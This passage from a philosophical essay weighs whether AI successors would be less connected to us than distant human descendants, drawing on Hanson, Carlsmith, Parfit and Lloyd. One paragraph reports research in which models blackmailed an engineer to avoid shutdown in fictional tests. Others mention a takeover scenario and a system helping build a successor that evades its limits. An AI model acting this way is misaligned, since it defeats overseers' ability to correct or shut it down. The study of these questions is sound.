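There are also reasons to doubt that anyone could do it. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he later listed this among the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise restraint in its use of AI, points out that a system that will not do something forbidden might still help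 to build a successor that will. One possible remedy is to require each system to pass on the same guarantee whenever it helps with AI development. But developers already struggle to steer one system's behaviour, and steering many generations would presumably be harder.

Evidence from current AI systems is mixed. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) tested how often language models gave to a partner they knew nothing about. In one commercial model, the rate rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. Companies can change a model without renaming it, so the rise may reflect a developer's decision more than drift in the system itself. Some effects were steadier in direction. For example, a bad report about a partner continued to reduce what the model gave across versions.

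*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes something closer to a line of successors. In 54 runs, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and certain values appeared from the first version to the last in most runs of every model. But stating a value is easy, and one older model, GPT-4o, kept the same value words through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart. The models may have preserved only a vocabulary. The runs also changed only the instructions, so the underlying models stayed the same throughout.

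We would also like to know where the AI line starts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 language models questions based on the World Values Survey, 150,000 queries to each, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other, a distance of at most 0.484 on the study's scale. On this measure, which tracks resemblance rather than connection, today's models start some way from us, though near enough to compare on the same scale.

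We also can't assume that only machines would stay the same, since the rates of the two lines may affect each other. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a human population that uses AI heavily and whose norms change over time. They warn of value lock-in if the alignment method doesn't adapt to those changes. If AIs trained on our present values helped keep later humans close to those values, r would rise in the human line as well. Humans could also raise r directly by living indefinitely or choosing their children's preferences, both of which MacAskill thinks technology may eventually allow.

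### Three ways to compare the lines

Nobody knows the true rates, so we can only work out what follows from assumed ones. Suppose the human line has connection 0.9^n after n generations and the AI line has 0.3 × 0.9^n. The AI line starts with 30% of the human line's connection, and both lines then lose 10% of their remaining connection each generation. The last column of the table assumes instead that the AI line loses only 1% each generation, which gives 0.3 × 0.99^n.

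| Generation | Years from now | Human line, 0.9^n | AI line, 0.3 × 0.9^n | AI line, 0.3 × 0.99^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.349 | 0.105 | 0.271 |
| 13 | 325 | 0.254 | 0.076 | 0.263 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.122 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.000027 | 0.000008 | 0.110 |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| Sum of all generations | | 10 | 3 | 30 |

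A "generation" here means 25 years in both lines, however often AIs replace each other. This matters because developers release new AI systems far more often than people have children. If a new AI took over every year and kept 99% of its predecessor's connection to us, only 78% would remain after 25 years. The AI line would then fade faster than the human line, even though it lost less at each step.

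We could compare the first two lines by the absolute gap, the human figure minus the AI figure. The gap is 0.7 at the start and about 0.00002 by generation 100, so by this measure the human advantage fades along with the connection.

We could instead compare the two lines by their ratio. At generation 100, both figures are below 0.00003, but the AI line still has 0.3 times the connection of the human line, as it did at the start and would after 40,000 generations.

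Or we could set a threshold below which connection no longer counts. With a threshold of 0.01, the AI line falls below it in generation 33 and the human line in generation 44. Between those generations only the human connection counts, and after that neither does. A different threshold would move both dates but hardly change the interval between them, because the AI line starts at 0.3, a level the human line takes about 11 generations, or some 285 years, to reach, and both lines fade at the same rate.

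The argument from fading connection needs either the absolute gap or a threshold. It fails under the ratio rule, since an AI successor would be just as far behind its human rival in the year one million as it is now. The ratio suits cases where we have to divide something fixed between two claimants according to their connection to us. If a will left everything to the only two surviving relatives in proportion to kinship, the closer one could get ten thirteenths of the estate however remote both were. The ratio is less well suited to deciding whether a lack of connection disqualifies someone, because that depends partly on how much connection there is to lack. Parfit's suggestion that a relation may lose its importance as it weakens fits this view. We return to how much weight a faint tie deserves when we discuss special ties.

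But the argument leaves out the absolute gap in the early generations. Summed over all generations, the human line has 10 units of connection and the AI line has 3, and 88% of that 7-unit gap falls in the first 20 generations, or 500 years. This sum assumes that connection can be added up and that each generation counts equally. Someone who cares only about who inherits from us directly would put even more weight on the beginning.

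The human line's early lead may not last long. If the AI line keeps 0.99 of its connection each generation, it overtakes the human line in the thirteenth generation, 325 years from now, and its total connection is three times as large. A defender of AI succession could argue that AIs would preserve more of our legacy in the long run. This claim is stronger than the conclusion of the argument from fading connection, and it depends on the assumption that AIs preserve our legacy better than our descendants do. Someone who prefers closeness in the near future would still favour humans for those three centuries.

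If human connection fades more slowly, the gap between the two lines is spread over a longer time. If both lines faded at r = 0.999, only 2% of the gap would occur in the first 500 years, and it would take about 17,000 years to reach half. Distant humans would still have almost no connection to us, but humans would remain much more connected to us than AIs for longer than writing has existed. At r = 0.9999, distant humans would keep 1.8% of the original connection, which would put the third step of the argument in doubt.

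Floors make far more difference to the totals. If the human line settled at 0.05 while the AI line fell to zero, that floor would add 2,000 units over 40,000 generations, and the early gap of 7 would hardly matter. If exact copying kept the AI line at 0.3 throughout, its total would be 12,000, against 10 for humans who went on fading at 0.9. So the finding that the gap lies early holds only if both lines fade towards zero, as the argument assumes.

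On that assumption, equality in the far future doesn't show how the two lines compare in the early centuries. Suppose AIs took over around 2100, three generations from now, and both lines faded at 0.9. The gap between them from then on would total 5.1 units. An opponent could concede that the lines are equal after the hundredth generation, including in the year one million, and give up only 0.0002 units of that gap.

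## Judging whether human values would drift as far as an AI's

Values are the part of wide connectedness that matters most in this debate, because most people who object that AIs would not be connected to us are thinking of values. They would probably not mind if people in the year one million spoke no language descended from ours, as long as those people still cared about each other. They fear AIs because AIs might care about nothing we care about.

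Value drift is change over time in what a population cares about, whether or not its earlier members would approve. If human values would drift as far from ours as an AI's, a lack of shared values doesn't count against AIs any more than against distant human descendants. If human values would stay within some range that AI values could leave, even very distant descendants would share something with us that AIs might not.

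People with this worry usually don't mind where a value came from. They would be glad to find that AIs were kind even if the AIs had learned nothing from us. It can be enough for them that AIs have values like ours, whereas wide connectedness also requires that we passed those values on.

### Hanson's case

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it reliably aims at what people want it to aim at. In 2023 Robin Hanson argued that our own descendants would be "unaligned" in this sense, even in a future without AI. He made three assumptions:

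1. Humans are culturally very plastic, so people with much the same biology can grow up to hold very different values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed a great deal, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. Hanson added that some of us may still be alive by then, and in conflict with descendants more powerful than us.

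In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defended these ideas. In one, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, that a few hundred years ago it took 1,000 years to double, and that 20,000 years ago it took 250,000. The last speed-up was therefore about 67-fold. Another of fiftyfold would be in line with the past and would cut the doubling time to less than four months. If values also changed fifty times faster, ten years would bring as much change in them as 500 years do now.

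Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suggested to Hanson that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if the total change eventually becomes very large. At that rate (r = 0.99 in the model above), we would lose half of our present values in 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. At fifty times the speed, it would take about 35 years, and most young adults would live to see it. Whether the third assumption is true therefore matters a lot for anyone who accepts human drift because it is slow.

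The third assumption is the weakest. Two earlier speed-ups are little evidence that another will come, and it is hard to see what could cause one in the next century except AI. Aaronson had trouble imagining a future in which technology keeps advancing but never toward AI. If AI causes the speed-up, then fast human drift is one of AI's effects, and an opponent of AI succession can treat it as a further reason for caution. Even without the third assumption, the first two make it likely that human values will change greatly over a million years.

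Hanson compared his forecast with the scenario that many people fear most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and, with its values greatly changed, kills everyone. He found three main differences. The first, which he doubted could matter much, is that people would have built the AI instead of giving birth to it. The second is that the change would come much faster, and the third is that one AI would be less likely than a whole world of agents to respect the property of humans it no longer needed.

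This list gives too little weight to the deaths. Older people whose descendants have strange values may at least retire on their investments, although Hanson admitted that this was far from assured if a decade brought a thousand years of change. But the objection to killing is separate from the objection to lack of connection, and it would apply equally to human descendants who killed their parents.

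### Whether human values have a stable core

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked Hanson whether human values had really changed so much. In Lantz's paraphrase, she suggests that our instrumental values, the things we want for the sake of something else, change a lot, while a core that includes experiencing happiness has changed little. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she would mind no longer caring whether she enjoyed her food. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also thinks we are poor judges of which of our values are core. For instance, we don't know whether we want profits so that people will like us or the reverse.

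Hanson also points out that we can describe the same value at many levels of generality, and this reply is harder to answer. Someone who loves a particular hip hop song may accept its loss if people still listen to hip hop, and accept the loss of hip hop if people still listen to music. They might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for deciding how general the description should be.

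How much drift we find depends largely on how specifically we describe the values. People's taste in particular songs hardly lasts a decade, but they have probably valued "something skilful and expressive" since the Stone Age, and an AI might value that too. Someone who describes human values in general terms and AI values in specific ones will find a stable core in the first and wild drift in the second, but only because the descriptions differ in detail.

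Grace was surer that she would not like a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger, though she couldn't say exactly what it lacked. Someone who enjoys an experience seemed to her to matter in a way that a process with no experiences does not, even if both behave as if they were trying to increase a number. Hanson answered that companies could cheaply add experience to AIs, and would if their customers cared about it. Grace doubted that it would be cheap, or that customers would think much about the long-term ethics. She suspected that people might prefer an assistant or a chauffeur with no experiences.

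Even if no particular value has lasted, human biology may limit how far human values can change. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel holds that biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share them. AI is therefore a natural focus for anyone who worries about future agents with very different and bad values. Garfinkel also thinks that technology and economic growth have changed societies much more than random drift has. He roughly guesses that without either, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. So human values may not drift arbitrarily far on their own, though new technology could still change them a great deal.

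Hanson sees no obvious limit to human plasticity, and finds the range of values human minds can produce frightening enough already. Biology would not limit people who had redesigned or given up their bodies, either. Hanson told Aaronson that even a world populated only by "ems", digital copies of human minds, would become strange, with no obvious limit on how strange.

These replies work better for the distant future than for the near one. Over the next few centuries, most people will presumably still have brains like ours, and the existence of some terrible human values doesn't show that human values range as widely as an AI's could. We can't count on our descendants still having such brains after 40,000 generations. Biology therefore gives some support to the idea that human descendants will at first be more connected to us than AI successors, but little reason to expect familiar values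 in the year one million.

### Where an AI line would start

AI minds could have almost any values, but that doesn't tell us which values they will have. Aaronson pointed out that the AIs that matter in practice are the ones we are likely to create. Hanson thinks people often mistakenly compare the strangest AIs of the far future with the humans of today. He expects that early AIs will almost certainly be a lot like us, and that only later ones will be very different.

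Hanson's claim in Quillette that AIs are our descendants depends on a broad definition of genes. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants', and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Because we want AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He compares opponents of AI successors to people who would ban leaving Earth for fear that space settlers, who don't exist yet, might one day outnumber those who stayed.

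On this definition, AIs are our descendants only if they inherit these things, so the definition can't also be our evidence that they do. The claim that they will is also in tension with the first half of Hanson's case. If culture changes so fast that our own descendants will soon seem strange to us, it is unclear why AIs would go on valuing friendship and democracy through many rounds of replacement. Hanson's answer is that laughter, love, law and markets exist because they are useful, so some version of each should survive. But markets might appear among aliens for the same reason, so their survival would make the future more familiar without connecting it to us. It is also far from clear that love would be useful to an AI.

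The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that training will fit AIs for the human economy to the conclusion that their values will be like ours in the relevant ways. An AI could do its job well without sharing our values, just as a good butler can serve a family for years without caring about them.

Some evidence suggests that AIs start fairly close to us. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, the company says it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text played such a large part in its training. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

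In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered a choice between the "coherent extrapolated volition" of one model, Claude 3 Opus, and that of a median human. The phrase means roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Hubinger called the choice "a pretty close call" and would probably have picked Claude, but remained very worried about future systems. This is one researcher's judgement about something nobody can observe. It also concerns values after reflection, so it doesn't conflict with the survey comparison in which most models' answers fell at or beyond the edge of the human range.

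Developers can also change the starting point. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

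They then got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In this text, the AI faced no temptation itself but advised people about their ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on close copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in audits of other situations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped, and the improvement lasted through later training by reward. So training can instil something that carries over to unfamiliar situations, as we would expect a value to do.

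Lindsey (2026), writing from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that problems may become harder to catch as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

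An AI's values can also depend on details of its training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training could end up with different values if researchers had first trained them on documents about different specifications for their behavior. Developers therefore have a good deal of influence over an AI's values.

We know less about how values change from one AI to the next. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values that different Claude models expressed in 300,000 conversations along four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Each model reflects slightly different choices about its character, so part of the variation is deliberate. Nobody has observed a long line of AIs that design their successors without human direction, and their values might change quite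 differently.

### Steering human values too

In 2024, Carlsmith asked what would follow if Hanson is right that human values would drift as far as those of AIs. He first reconstructed Hanson's complaint about people who fear future AIs more than future humans. These people fear AIs more because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. According to Hanson, neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

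Carlsmith doubts that Hanson has refuted either belief, since laws may not protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power, and human values may not drift as far as Hanson expects. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that human values would change until our descendants were like "paperclippers", imaginary AIs that want only to turn everything into paperclips, and that their world would be worthless from our point of view. Anyone who wants the future to have value would then have a reason to influence the values of future humans as well, but no reason to worry less about AI.

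This casts doubt on the fourth step of the argument from fading connection, the judgement that a weak connection to us doesn't disqualify very distant humans from inheriting the world. The step is easy to accept if we picture people with odd clothes and an unknown language, but much harder if we picture people with no interest in love, knowledge or anyone's suffering. If the connection that fades includes everything we think valuable, many of us would sooner say that both the human and AI lines had gone wrong. AIs would still not be *specially* disqualified, but only because the distant humans would be disqualified too.

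We can steer future values without fixing today's values forever, and Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. He also rejects Hanson's description of steering as brainwashing or lobotomising future people. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If we divert it towards a button that will create Bill, a deontologist (someone who thinks morality is a matter of duties and rules), we have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

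Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not control the future to fill it with people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, since almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values instead. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered.

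His own test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it was wrong and he came to agree, then he would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to prevent its abolition. Abolition would therefore be a change he endorsed, whereas worrying drift is change that the earlier people would still reject after fully understanding it and thinking it over.

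The two kinds of change can take a society equally far from its original values. One society might free its slaves because its members came to see that slavery was wrong, while another might introduce slavery because it was profitable. A survey could record the same amount of change in both, so we can't judge from the amount of change alone whether a future would be bad by our standards.

People disagree about how the Greeks would judge us. In conversation with Hanson, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said that most people from the past would endorse most of our values on reflection. Hanson thought they would hate that we no longer worship their gods, honour our family lines or treat elders with respect, and that we are more promiscuous and self-indulgent. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient religion was practical, and that a worshipper of Apollo who learned that worship no longer served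 any purpose would be content to stop. Hanson thought this could not be true of attitudes to marriage, war or death, which few people held for practical reasons. He also thinks arguments have seldom been the main cause of changes in values.

Carlsmith replies that if argument had little to do with how values changed between the ancient Greeks and us, the Greeks might be horrified by us even on reflection. Their example would then be a strange one to follow, because by copying their lack of control over later values, we would be inviting a future that would horrify us on reflection too.

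The test is also hard to apply. Aaronson imagined that Plato would be disoriented at first but might find our world ordinary after a decade in it. By then he might have found good reasons for our values, or he might just have got used to them. Only the first would count as endorsement in Carlsmith's sense, and an observer would find it difficult to tell which had happened.

We can ask the same question of both lines. Even if an AI line moved further from our present values than a human line, it could arrive at values we would endorse while the human line went wrong. Many people expect humans to do better. Hanson describes their view as being that Plato would come to agree with us only because he is human too, and he replies that early AIs will begin on the same path as we do. That may be so, but an AI could fully understand our arguments without being moved by them, and the experiments on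 Claude don't rule this out for future systems.

Hanson's strongest reason against steering is practical. He told Grace that it was neither feasible nor fair to try to reduce the risk that our descendants will abandon what we care about. He thinks it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had tried to decide what all future computers could be like. Enforcing such limits on values would take some form of global government, which he considers enormously dangerous. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort about control. But developers already shape an AI's values whenever they train it, so they can try to do this well without a world government, whereas nobody has a comparable way to shape the values of humans 10,000 generations from now.

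### A loss that would come anyway

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that value drift will continue whoever is in charge. Values change wherever agents vary and some spread at the expense of others, a process older than our species. Even if we aligned the first AIs smarter than us, later AIs might not share our values, and humans would keep changing too. Barnett concedes that a permanent and very strict global regime might stop the drift, but thinks such a regime could be worse than the drift.

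Critics answered that whoever had the most computing and military power could intervene when values moved in a direction they disliked. Barnett's claim and the argument from fading connection therefore both hold only if nobody locks values in.

Another critic compared Barnett's view to telling Alice, a ten-year-old with a car speeding towards her, that her life isn't really at stake because in 20 years she will have changed so much that she won't be the same person. Barnett changed Alice's age to 90 and said it would not be extremely bad if the car killed her painlessly, because she would very probably die within the next several years anyway.

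Alice's age matters because at ten she might lose 70 years, and at 90 only a few. Which Alice humanity resembles depends on how fast human values would drift without AI. On Hanson's fast forecast, our descendants might become strange to us within decades, and a takeover by equally strange AIs would bring the loss forward only slightly. At 1% per generation, humans would still have half of our values 1,700 years from now, so if AIs with none of those values took over in 2100, we would lose most of that time. We can't tell these cases apart by looking at the year one million, just as we can't tell whether Alice is ten or 90 today from the fact that she will almost certainly be dead in a hundred years.

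A driver who deliberately ran over a 90-year-old woman could not defend himself by saying that she would have died soon. The certainty of a later loss can make an earlier one smaller, but it doesn't entitle anyone to cause the earlier one. Likewise, if a handover to AI would deprive our children and grandchildren of a world that shared their values, the fact that some later generation would have lost that world anyway would not justify the handover.

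How values change also matters. Barnett's critics object to treating a takeover by something alien as the same kind of event as people wanting different things once they are richer, even if one set of values replaces another in both cases. Aaronson prefers gradual change because it gives people more opportunity to influence what replaces them.

Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are really worried about catastrophes, which he defines as places where a civilisation can get stuck for good. He compares these to rocks in front of a canoe, and the eventual outcome of drift to a distant shore. We have a reason to steer around the rocks wherever we end up landing. An AI takeover could be such a catastrophe, but humans could also get stuck without AI. Hanson himself fears a civilisation that confines its descendants to the solar system, prevents them from changing much, and then slowly decays.

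## Keeping weak connection apart from distance in time

A critic might object that the argument from fading connection brings back a discount for time. If people mattered less as their connection to us shrank, later people would generally matter less than earlier ones, and anyone who defended AI succession on these grounds would have to accept that most of humanity's future matters little. The objection is awkward for the argument's defenders because they borrow their account of connection from Parfit, an influential opponent of discounting for time.

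### Parfit's case against discounting

Governments often have to compare costs today with benefits decades away. Economists usually reduce the later figures by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the "social discount rate". Parfit accepted this for sums of money when inflation will make money worth less, but he objected to discounting people's welfare or deaths in the same way. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), he wrote that a mere difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral". Delay is only roughly correlated with other facts that do matter.

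Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, took his main example from nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for thousands of years. He wrote that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, and he called this conclusion outrageous. His arithmetic is slightly off, since the factor after 400 years is about 300 million and only reaches a billion after about 425. He made a similar slip in the 1981 paper, where he said that a rate of 10% makes next year's effects over ten times as important as those twenty years away, when the true figure is about six. Neither slip damages his case, because anyone who rejects a ratio of a billion to one will also reject 300 million to one.

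In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made the same point from the later person's position. They asked readers to imagine learning, just after turning 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. Cleopatra lived a little over 2,000 years ago, so even at a discount rate of 1% a year, people in her time could have treated a death today as some 700 million times less important than a death among themselves. At that rate, her dessert might have counted for more than the reader's life.

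Over a million years, even a tiny discount rate has absurd results. A rate of 0.1% a year shrinks the weight of an event by a factor of about 10^434, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nothing that happened in the year one million, to any number of people, could then matter as much as a stubbed toe today. The argument from fading connection would be worthless if it relied on a rate like that.

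People who discount for time usually have a reason, and Parfit considered six of them. One is that predictions about the distant future are less likely to come true. We might expect someone to find a cure for radiation sickness within 400 years, and so think a leak then would be much less likely to kill anyone. This is a good reason to worry less about the leak, but any death it did cause would matter just as much. Probability also doesn't fall at a fixed rate, and some predictions become more likely as we look further ahead. For example, a steel drum of waste is more likely to have rusted through in 400 years than in four.

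Another reason to give less weight to benefits for later people is that our successors will probably be richer. An extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and we may also think an equal benefit matters less when it goes to someone better off. Parfit accepted both points but replied that they are reasons to favour people who are worse off, and some later people may be worse off than we are.

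Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, answer that we should also ask who would have to make the sacrifice. Many wealthy Victorians were better off than many people who are poor now. But sacrifices for today's poor would have been a heavy burden for those Victorians, whereas today's billionaires could do much more and still be extremely rich. That seems fair, but it is a point about wealth, and we can apply it without giving anyone's welfare less weight because they live later.

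Economists also point out that we can reinvest benefits we receive early. Parfit replied that this isn't true of every benefit. If a new airport would destroy beautiful countryside, we can't invest next year's enjoyment of the view to get more of it later. Compensating people for later harms might also cost less, because money set aside now has time to grow, but that is irrelevant if nobody is actually going to pay the compensation.

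Others fear that without a discount rate, we could have to make any amount of sacrifice for small benefits that stretch far into the future. Parfit thought they should say directly that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. If they adopt a discount rate instead, it may lead them to prevent a minor catastrophe soon rather than a major one later, even when both would cost the same to prevent. He also rejected the argument that a democratic government should discount because its voters do. A majority might want to wage an aggressive war without caring about the foreigners it would kill, but that wouldn't make the majority right. The sixth argument, from our special ties to our own children, belongs with the question of what such ties can add.

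In all these cases, the date stands in for something else, such as probability or wealth, and Parfit's advice was to weigh that other thing directly. We already do this with distance in space. Our families often live in the same building as us, and most of our fellow citizens live nearer to us than foreigners do, but nobody proposes that we care less about people by a certain percentage for each yard of distance.

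### A discount for weak connection

Connection could be one of the things for which the date stands in. In his 1982 paper, Parfit argued that it sometimes is, though only for the concern that each of us has for our own future. He was attacking a view held by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that a rational person should be equally concerned about every part of their future. His argument has two premises:

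1. Psychological connectedness is one of the important relations that make up a person's identity over time, and it can weaken over long periods.
2. It is not irrational to give an important relation less weight where it is weaker.

So we are not irrational if we care less about the parts of our own future to which we are less connected. Our concern is reduced because the connections have weakened, and Parfit stressed that this discount is "not with respect to time itself".

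The first premise depends on Parfit's view that a person's identity consists only in physical and psychological continuities. He thought most people instead believe in a further fact that makes a future person either wholly me or not me at all. The second premise is harder to reject. Someone who denied it would have to say that it is irrational to think friendship or complicity in a crime less important because there is less of it.

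Parfit concluded only that we are permitted to care less about our old age. He allowed that ordinary lives might always contain enough connectedness to justify equal concern throughout. He thought we would have to give less importance to our relation to a future person only if we had hardly any connectedness to that person.

Defenders of equal concern can reply that all of my future is equally mine. Parfit agreed but thought this too trivial to settle anything, since all pains are equally pains and some still hurt more than others. He saw that the comparison is imperfect, because one pain can be more painful than another but no part of my future is more mine. He therefore had to complete his answer by talking about people at particular times. Any reason I have for special concern about my old age lies in the relation between me now and me then. On Parfit's view, this relation consists partly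 of connections that come in degrees, even though identity does not.

A discount for weak connection works differently from a discount for time. Parfit noted that it would seldom apply over the near future, since I may be about as closely connected to myself in five years as I am to myself in five minutes. A discount for time of 5% a year would already have removed 22% of the weight after five years. The two discounts can also conflict. Suppose a man expects an illness that will leave him confused for two years, unable to remember his family or his plans, before he recovers completely. He is less connected to himself next year than to himself in five years, so a discount for weak connection would let him care less about the nearer period, which no ordinary discount for time could do.

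So Parfit's two positions are consistent. He objected to using the date as a stand-in for other things, and when he thought one of those things mattered, he weighed it separately. In the 1982 paper he granted, for the sake of argument, that nearness in time can't affect what it is rational to care about.

### Why the discount does not extend to other people

Even if I may care less about my own old age because I am weakly connected to it, it doesn't follow that we may care less about people in the year one million for the same reason. The 1982 argument is about prudence, the special concern that people have for themselves. That concern depends on a tie between me now and me later, so when the tie weakens, some of the special concern may reasonably go too. My duty not to poison a stranger doesn't depend on such a tie, so it is no weaker if the stranger and I have no direct psychological connection.

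Parfit himself argued in the opposite direction. He imagined a young man who spends his money on small pleasures instead of investing it for greater benefits in old age, when he will be poorer. If the young man is only weakly connected to his older self, Parfit could no longer call him irrational. But the young man is still imposing a greater burden for the sake of a smaller benefit. Parfit suggested that we should perhaps call this morally wrong, even though the young man will bear the burden himself, and in *Reasons and Persons* he dropped the "perhaps". The old man loses some of his claim to special treatment as the young man's future self, but he keeps the moral protection that everyone has. By analogy, fading connection could at most reduce our descendants' claim on us to that of strangers.

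We can test this with a woman in the year one million who is in severe pain because we buried nuclear waste badly. If connection faded by a thousandth in each generation, her connection to us would be about 4 × 10^-18 of its original strength. If the importance of her pain shrank in proportion, the agony of eight billion people like her would matter about as much as a thirty-millionth of one person's agony today. This is as outrageous as Parfit's result about the billion deaths, even though it comes from a discount for weak connection and not from one for time.

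We can vary her date and her connection to us separately. If she lived today in a remote valley and shared none of our beliefs, aims or traditions, few of us would think that made her pain matter less. If she lived in the year one million, but in a community that had preserved our language and values for 40,000 generations, it would be strange to think her pain mattered more than that of neighbours whose ancestors had let those things go. Other facts could still affect what we ought to do about the waste, such as how likely it is to leak or whether doctors in her time could treat her.

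The argument from fading connection concerns whether weak connection disqualifies someone from inheriting the world. It doesn't require us to discount anyone's pain, because someone with a weak claim to inherit can still have a strong claim to be spared harm. My neighbour has no claim on my estate, but he has a right to expect that I won't burn down his house. Someone who rejected the argument's fourth step and held that very distant humans have less claim on the future than our grandchildren do could still consistently count the distant humans' suffering in full. Likewise, if an AI can suffer, its lack of connection to us is no reason to ignore its suffering.

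### Lloyd's defence of nearness in time

Moral philosophers who have written about pure time preference broadly agree that the rate should be zero, as Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. One exception is Lloyd (2021), who defends what he calls Robust Temporalism in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. On this view, nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives, and does so in itself rather than through probability, wealth or kinship.

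Lloyd begins with a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can stop only one. Many of the people he has asked think she should save the 5,000.

Lloyd also re-examines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that critics of discounting often cite. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd points out that people can think two deaths equally bad and still think that we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Other answers in the survey support his view. When comparing two programmes, 54% preferred one that saves 100 lives now and 50 lives 25 years from now to one that saves 55 now and 105 lives 25 years from now, although the second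 saves ten more people. The median respondent said that a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to be as good as one that saves 100 this year.

Such answers may partly reflect doubts about whether the later benefits would arrive, as Frederick suspected. The bunker case has the same problem. Lloyd asks us to hold everything else equal, but it is hard to forget that somebody might evacuate the second town within seventy years. Most of its future residents are also not yet born, and some people think we owe more to those who already exist. Lloyd has a better answer to the charge that we fail to imagine later people vividly. We can suppose that life in the two towns is almost identical, which should make their residents equally easy to picture. Many people still choose the nearer town.

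An intuition about seventy years is also very little evidence about a million. To prefer preventing 5,000 deaths to preventing 6,000 deaths seventy years later, we need to discount the later deaths by only about 17%, or 0.26% a year. If we kept applying that rate for a million years, one death at the start would count as much as about 10^1131 deaths at the end.

Lloyd would not apply the discount indefinitely. He agrees that we could never justify saving one person today instead of a billion people in the future, however far in the future they live. He therefore holds that the weight we give to future lives must level off above zero, because we have a general duty to save people. This duty can be stronger towards people nearer to us in time, but it never disappears. If that minimum weight were one five-hundredth, a billion deaths in the distant future would count for as much as two million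 today. Lloyd defends time preference, but he too rejects the kind of discount rate that Parfit was attacking.

If the discount on future lives levels off, our duties can, oddly, reverse as time passes. Suppose lives count fully today and half as much at any distance of fifty years or more, and we must choose between saving 60 people from death in 50 years and 100 people from death in 100 years. Today the 60 count as 30 and the 100 count as 50, so we should plan to save the 100. But in fifty years the 60 will count fully and the 100 will still count as 50, so we should then switch to saving the 60. Today we therefore have a reason to stop our future selves from doing what will by then be their duty.

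Lloyd accepts this and argues that special ties sometimes have the same effect. He imagines setting up a charitable foundation while married to an archaeologist, knowing that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. During the first marriage, he might have a moral reason to commit the foundation permanently to a museum for his first wife's discoveries, even though he will later have a strong reason to spend the money on his second wife's research.

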